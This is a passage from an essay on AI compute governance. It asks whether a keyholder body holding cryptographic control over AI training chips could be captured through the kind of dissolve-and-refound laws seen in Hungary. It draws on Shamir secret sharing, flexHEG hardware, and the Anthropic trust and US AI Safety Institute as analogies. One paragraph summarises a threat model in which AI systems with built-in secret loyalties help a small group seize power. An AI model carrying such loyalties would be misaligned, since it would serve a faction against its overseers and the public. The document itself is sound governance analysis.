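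Opinion in Hungary did not simply follow party lines. Two Hungarian rights groups criticised the draft amendment, according to Reuters' *Hungary rights groups criticise legislation to oust president* (2026). Human Rights Watch accepted that the government had a mandate to undo the stacking of institutions with loyalists, but objected to the lack of due process and to a public consultation of only five days. It compared the new age limit for constitutional judges to Fidesz's lowering of the judicial retirement age in 2011, which the European Court found unlawful the following year. By contrast, Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026) argued that Sulyok's apparent partiality and his failure to respond consistently to earlier illiberal changes justified the exceptional and temporary change.

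An exception for captured institutions is a problem because every new majority can claim it, and a large majority does not show that the claim is justified. In 2022 Fidesz won almost 68% of the seats with 54% of the vote, and Magyar's party later won 70% with the same share (Sadurski 2026, *Magyar’s Constitutional Moment*). Under such an electoral system, the winner can meet a two-thirds requirement without anyone else's agreement, both to end a term and to choose the next officeholder.

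If an exception is allowed, someone the government did not choose should hear the case against each official, the government should not be able to pick the replacements alone, and the exception should expire. The Hungarian amendment meets the last condition for the presidency, since the new head of state serves only until a new constitution takes effect, and for at most five years. It also lets the constitutional judges elect their own president again, according to OSW, a Polish research institute. But the governing party had enough votes to choose Sulyok's successor by itself, and nobody independent heard his case before he was removed. The government could have waited for the Venice Commission's opinion, which it will now get almost five months after he left office.

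## Could a body holding the keys to AI computing power be dissolved and refounded?

When András Jóri lost his post as Hungary's data protection commissioner, he also lost the power to order companies to delete data. Members of a keyholder body might keep their power after losing office, because they would hold cryptographic keys and the computers would not check whether the person using a key was lawfully in office. A government could appoint nine new members by law while the computers still responded only to the old nine. Or the law could transfer the keys along with the body's files and other property, and the new members could start work the next morning. The outcome would depend on how the body's designers had set up the keys.

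### The proposal

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) discusses joint control as a way to prevent dangerous training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. The largest runs need huge numbers of specialised chips. Several parties, such as government regulators, independent auditors or an international body, would decide together how to use large amounts of computing power through digital "votes" and "vetoes". Manufacturers would modify the chips to start a job only when all the parties have signed it cryptographically. A less strict version would require only some of the parties to sign, such as six of nine.

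Sastry and colleagues called this "future-oriented, speculative" and thought that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. They mentioned a precedent in permissive action links, the locks that require several authorised people to unlock a nuclear weapon. But those people all belong to one chain of command, so the locks help much less against the government at the top of it than against an accident or a rogue officer.

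*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. The people seizing power could include the government's own leaders, who would no longer need human supporters if they replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could also build secret loyalties into AI systems, and a few senior people in a company or government could get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Among other remedies, the paper recommends that AI projects share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders. A keyholder body would be another way to prevent exclusive access, since nobody could run the largest computations alone.

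The proposal also needs suitable hardware. Sastry and colleagues describe a simple version in which each chip stores a digital licence that a regulator renews from time to time, and the chip stops working or slows down if the licence expires. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research agency ARIA, describes a more ambitious version called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each powerful chip would sit in a tamper-proof box with a small second processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer and enforces agreed limits. The limits could change over time, so it matters who may change them.

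No such keyholder body seems to exist yet. The flexHEG modules were still "conceptual" in June 2025, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025).

### How to split a key

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the classic method for splitting a secret number into shares. Any group that meets the threshold can reconstruct the secret, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

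Suppose there are three holders, the threshold is two, and the secret is 7. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Whoever sets up the system picks a random number, here 5, and calculates 7 + 5x for each holder, where x is the holder's number.

| Holder | Original share, from 7 + 5x | Refreshed share, from 7 + 8x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, so 1 | 15, so 4 |
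| 2 | 17, so 6 | 23, so 1 |
| 3 | 22, so 0 | 31, so 9 |

The rule 7 + 5x describes a straight line, and the secret is its value at x = 0. Two points are enough to find a line. If the first two holders compare their original shares, they see that the value rises by 5 from one holder to the next. Subtracting 5 from the first holder's share takes them back to x = 0 and gives 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. A single holder can't find the secret, because each of the eleven possible secrets has a line that runs through her point, and she has no reason to prefer one of them. For a threshold of six, the designer uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Real secrets are far larger numbers, and holders can use their shares to sign an order jointly without assembling the secret in one place.

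The holders can also refresh their shares without changing the secret. If they add 3 to the first share, 6 to the second and 9 to the third, the new shares are 4, 1 and 9, the same shares that 7 + 8x would give. Any two of the new shares still give 7. But combining the first holder's old share, 1, with the second holder's new share, also 1, produces a flat line and the wrong secret, 1. A former holder who kept her old share therefore cannot recover the secret by combining it with one current holder's new share.

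Refreshing the shares does not change the secret, so two former holders can still combine their old shares, 1 and 6, to get 7. If enough former holders have kept their shares, the new body needs a new secret, and the hardware must accept the new secret and reject the old one.

A fourth holder would need the value at x = 4, which is 39, or 6 modulo 11. Any two current holders can work it out together, and cryptographers have methods that let them do so without revealing the secret. A single holder can't, and neither can a minister who has only the statute that appointed the fourth holder. New holders can therefore get their shares only from enough old holders to meet the threshold, or from someone who has the whole secret. If a ministry keeps a complete backup of the key for emergencies, splitting the key does not restrain that ministry.

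### Legal office and working control

In one possible design, the keys belong to the office. Each member's share of a key is on a smart card in a safe at the body's headquarters, and she may use the card only while she holds her post. If a successor clause transfers the old body's property and staff to a new body, the cards go too, without the old members having to hand them over. This design is natural for a public institution because work continues smoothly when a member dies, resigns or reaches the end of her term.

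In the other design, the hardware stores a list of the holders whose approval counts, and it changes the list only if enough current holders approve. A law can end those holders' posts, salaries and legal authority, but it cannot by itself transfer working keys. After a termination clause takes effect, the old members therefore still have the working keys, even though the new members hold the legal office.

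The government would probably then order the old members to approve their successors, with penalties for refusing. Many would comply, and they should if the reform is ordinary and lawful. A takeover is still possible under the second design, but the government needs at least six people to act, and each of them can get legal advice first.

A keyholder may be able to challenge an order to hand over her key in court, because the order is a decision addressed to her. In Hungary, András Baka had no dismissal to challenge. If the keyholder wins before handing over the key, the judgment would also help her more than Jóri's helped him, because nobody else would be doing her job yet.

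### What the state, the owner and the chip maker can still do

Keys restrict only what particular hardware will do. The state can still arrest the members, seize the building, close the facility or build another without such locks. A government would struggle to do most of this unnoticed, whereas a successor clause can transfer control of a computing facility in one sentence of a long bill.

The facility's owner controls the electricity, the cooling, the network and the doors. It can therefore switch off the machines, and in time replace them, whatever the keyholders decide.

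The chip maker may have the most power, because it usually supplies the software updates. Sastry and colleagues expected that new rules would reach the chips through updates to their built-in software, and that the chip maker could administer the licences. If an update can change the list of keyholders, the maker effectively has all nine votes, and so does any government that can give the maker orders. The designers could also require the keyholders to approve updates, but the keyholders could then delay an urgent security fix.

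*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips that tampering can permanently disable before an attacker gets around the rules or extracts the secret keys. A government that took a facility with these chips by force might find them useless. This risk is a good deterrent only if the government badly needs that particular facility and has no others to use instead.

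The keys may also lose value over time. Sastry and colleagues pointed out that developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability, and that better methods might let them spread one training run over several smaller data centres. They still expected the most capable models to need the most computing power. As long as that remains true, a keyholder body at one large facility would have some control over the most advanced work.

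### The costs of a lock that no law can open

With a threshold of six out of nine, any four members can stop the facility. They might withhold approval for good or bad reasons, or they might have lost their keys. A lower threshold makes a lockout less likely, but it also leaves a government fewer people to persuade or frighten. A spare copy of the secret would prevent lockouts, but whoever keeps it could act alone.

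The second design also weakens removal for cause. If a court finds that a member took bribes, she loses her office, but her key still works until six of the other eight members approve a change to the list. If several members were involved, that may never happen. Voters can't do much about it either. A government that inherited a captured keyholder body might have as good a complaint as Donald Tusk's government had about Polish public television, but it couldn't use company law to fix the problem.

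Sastry and colleagues recognised a general version of this problem. Joint control makes it harder for one actor to act recklessly, but it also gives "enormous power" to everyone who can veto a technical advance. They noted that well-meant vetoes in other fields have blocked useful projects, including some that served the goals the vetoes were supposed to protect.

The warning about centralisation seems more serious when a government can abolish and replace the body that holds the keys. Control over computing is fairly widely spread today, though a few companies dominate the production of AI chips. A keyholder body for a country's large facilities would create a single point of control. If a government later took over that body, it could have more power over AI than if the body had never existed. The case for a keyholder body therefore depends on how hard it would be to replace, and people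 should settle that before they create one.

Members also need information about a computation to judge it, and the details may be trade secrets or private data. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving one fact about a computation without revealing the rest. Such proofs would let the body keep less information on file, so less could pass under a successor clause to new members whom the companies never agreed to trust.

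A compromise between the two designs may be possible. The hardware could accept new holders at once if six current ones approve, and otherwise only after a public waiting period and with a court's signature. This would prevent holders from blocking a lawful reform forever and a government from taking control overnight. The waiting period would have to be long enough for a court to act. Slovakia's law on the whistleblower office was due to take effect 40 days after the government approved it, so a delay of several months would be safer. However, the court would become a more attractive target for capture.

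### Nine members and a threshold of six

An invented country has a keyholder body with nine members and a threshold of six. Three members' terms end every two years, starting two years after a new government takes office. The government chooses every new member, and nobody leaves early. The table shows how many of the government's appointees have working keys.

| Years in office | Ordinary turnover | Replacement law, keys belong to the office | Replacement law, old holders refuse to approve new ones | Replacement law with a transitional arrangement |
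|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Under ordinary turnover, the government's appointees cannot approve anything on their own until year four. In year two there are three of them, one short of the four needed to block a decision. If parliament sits for four years, the government faces an election at about the time its appointees can approve decisions alone.

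A replacement law that transfers the keys to a new body removes this wait and gives the government nine appointees on the first day. A transitional arrangement that lets the old members finish their terms in the new body restores the wait. The government then reaches six appointees in year four, even though it has changed the body's name, staff and procedures immediately. Leaving out this arrangement would be a warning sign here too.

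The zeros in the fourth column reflect much more protection than the original rules provided. Under those rules, the government would have had six appointees by year four, but in this column it still has none in year six, and members whose terms ended years ago are running the facility. A hardware rule that depends on the holders' approval lets them block ordinary turnover as well as a takeover. Even without a replacement law, they could refuse to admit the three people the government lawfully appoints in year two.

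The government also has less conspicuous options. It could leave all nine members in place and cut the threshold to three, a number its appointees would reach in year two. Or it could add six seats and keep the threshold at six, which would give it control immediately. If the threshold had to stay at two-thirds of the membership, the government would need to add eighteen seats, which would be hard to pass off as a technical adjustment. Both the statute and the hardware should therefore protect the threshold and the number of seats as well as the members' terms.

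Who appoints the members matters even more than the timetable. If the government could fill only one of every three vacancies, it would have two appointees in year four and never more than three. Other institutions, such as the opposition parties, the courts or professional bodies, would have to choose the rest. But a replacement law can change who appoints members as easily as it can end their terms, as Slovakia's broadcasting law did in 2024.

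Existing law would probably not protect the nine members much. None of the EU's rules on early dismissal covers keyholders, and the US Congress could close a keyholder body it had created. An international body would be harder for one parliament to dissolve, but the country hosting the facility could still leave the treaty and take the building.

These conclusions follow from the invented rules, not from past cases. Three real institutions provide some evidence of how people behave when control changes hands, but only by analogy, since none of them controls access to a computing facility.

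### The internet's root key

The domain name system translates internet names into numerical addresses. A set of extensions called DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let a computer check that an address is genuine, and the chain of signatures begins with one root key. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, recognised members of the technical community help guard this key by taking part in the ceremonies at which it is generated, backed up and used. They must not be directly affiliated with the organisations that run the root, which are the non-profit ICANN, its affiliate PTI and the company Verisign.

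*DNSSEC Information* explains that some of these representatives are crypto officers and others hold shares of a recovery key. It also provides the scripts, audit logs and photographs of past ceremonies. Duero's *Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Rollover* shows two safes, one for the hardware that stores the key and another for the smart cards that go with it.

Until 2016, ICANN operated the root's central functions, Verisign maintained the root zone, and an agency of the US Commerce Department administered it. The agency's role ended on 1 October 2016, according to BTW Media. PTI took over ICANN's operating role, but it works under a contract from ICANN and uses ICANN's facilities, property and staff, as IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) sets out.

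The change led to a small edit in the software for the 27th key ceremony. Internet Society's *27th DNS Root Key Ceremony* includes a participant's statement that the organisation's name in certain certificates had changed from "ICANN/IANA" to "PTI". The name appeared only in a request that "doesn't go anywhere". A new operator can evidently take legal responsibility for a split key with little disruption to the arrangements around it.

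This change of operator resembles the design in which the keys belong to the office, since the new operator could use the old one's premises and equipment. But everyone involved had planned the change together, so we can learn little from it about what the representatives would do if a government tried to take the key from them.

The root key has another protection, which a computing facility would lack. Many independent network operators keep their own record of which root key to trust, and a replacement key works for an operator's users only after the operator updates that record. BTW Media notes that users can lose service if operators have not made the update. Someone who took over PTI and created a new key would need all these operators to cooperate, although anyone who obtained the existing key could use it without their cooperation. At a single computing facility, only the hardware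 in that building has to accept a new key. By analogy, a keyholder body would be harder to replace if several independent organisations had to recognise its new members before their keys worked.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A trust elects four of the seven directors of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic created it because company law allowed directors to balance profit against the public interest but did not make them accountable to anyone except shareholders. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant in the autumn of 2026. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. The trustees do not approve individual computations, but the comparison with keyholders is useful because the trust's founders also had to decide who could abolish it.

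*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described the three ways to amend the trust at the time. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders could also amend the trust without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" against them. The required majority would grow over time, because the commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful.

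Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. In October the blog post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the company's charter and found nothing that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. The rule for ending the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Two weeks later, just before Anthropic filed to go public, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that many of the trust's terms were still undisclosed.

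Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) changed the balance of power. It gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while the trust keeps its power to elect and remove a majority of the board. Employees get a separate class of stock with votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that the founders' special share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in their company.

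If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can overrule the trust include the managers its directors are supposed to supervise. That is a weakness if founders and staff agree on something reckless, but a safeguard if the trustees do, since trustees choose their own colleagues and no voter or shareholder can replace them. The filing even allows for the trust's special stock ceasing to exist. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, so that duty could outlast the trust that was meant to enforce it.

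A keyholder body could copy the idea of a failsafe that becomes harder to use as the stakes rise, but it should make the terms public. While the agreement was private, outsiders could not tell how secure the trustees' power was, and a keyholder whose position depends on an unpublished clause may have reason to be cautious with whoever can use it. A company's charter also does not bind parliament, so even a perfectly drafted trust would protect keyholders only from the company's owners and managers.

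### The US AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department in 2023 to test advanced AI models and develop guidance on their risks. In June 2025 the new administration's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre stayed in the same department and kept working with companies that agreed to have their models tested, but Lutnick put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness.

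No act of Congress was needed, because the executive had created the institute and could reshape it. The renaming was not a case of abolishing and replacing an institution to remove an officeholder, since the institute's head had no fixed term and the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had already left in February. A new administration may reasonably set new priorities for an office of this kind.

Similarly, if a keyholder body existed only by a minister's decision, a later minister could rename it and give it new instructions on which computations to approve. All nine members might keep their posts and their working keys. If they followed the instructions, neither a transitional arrangement nor a cryptographic lock would prevent the change.
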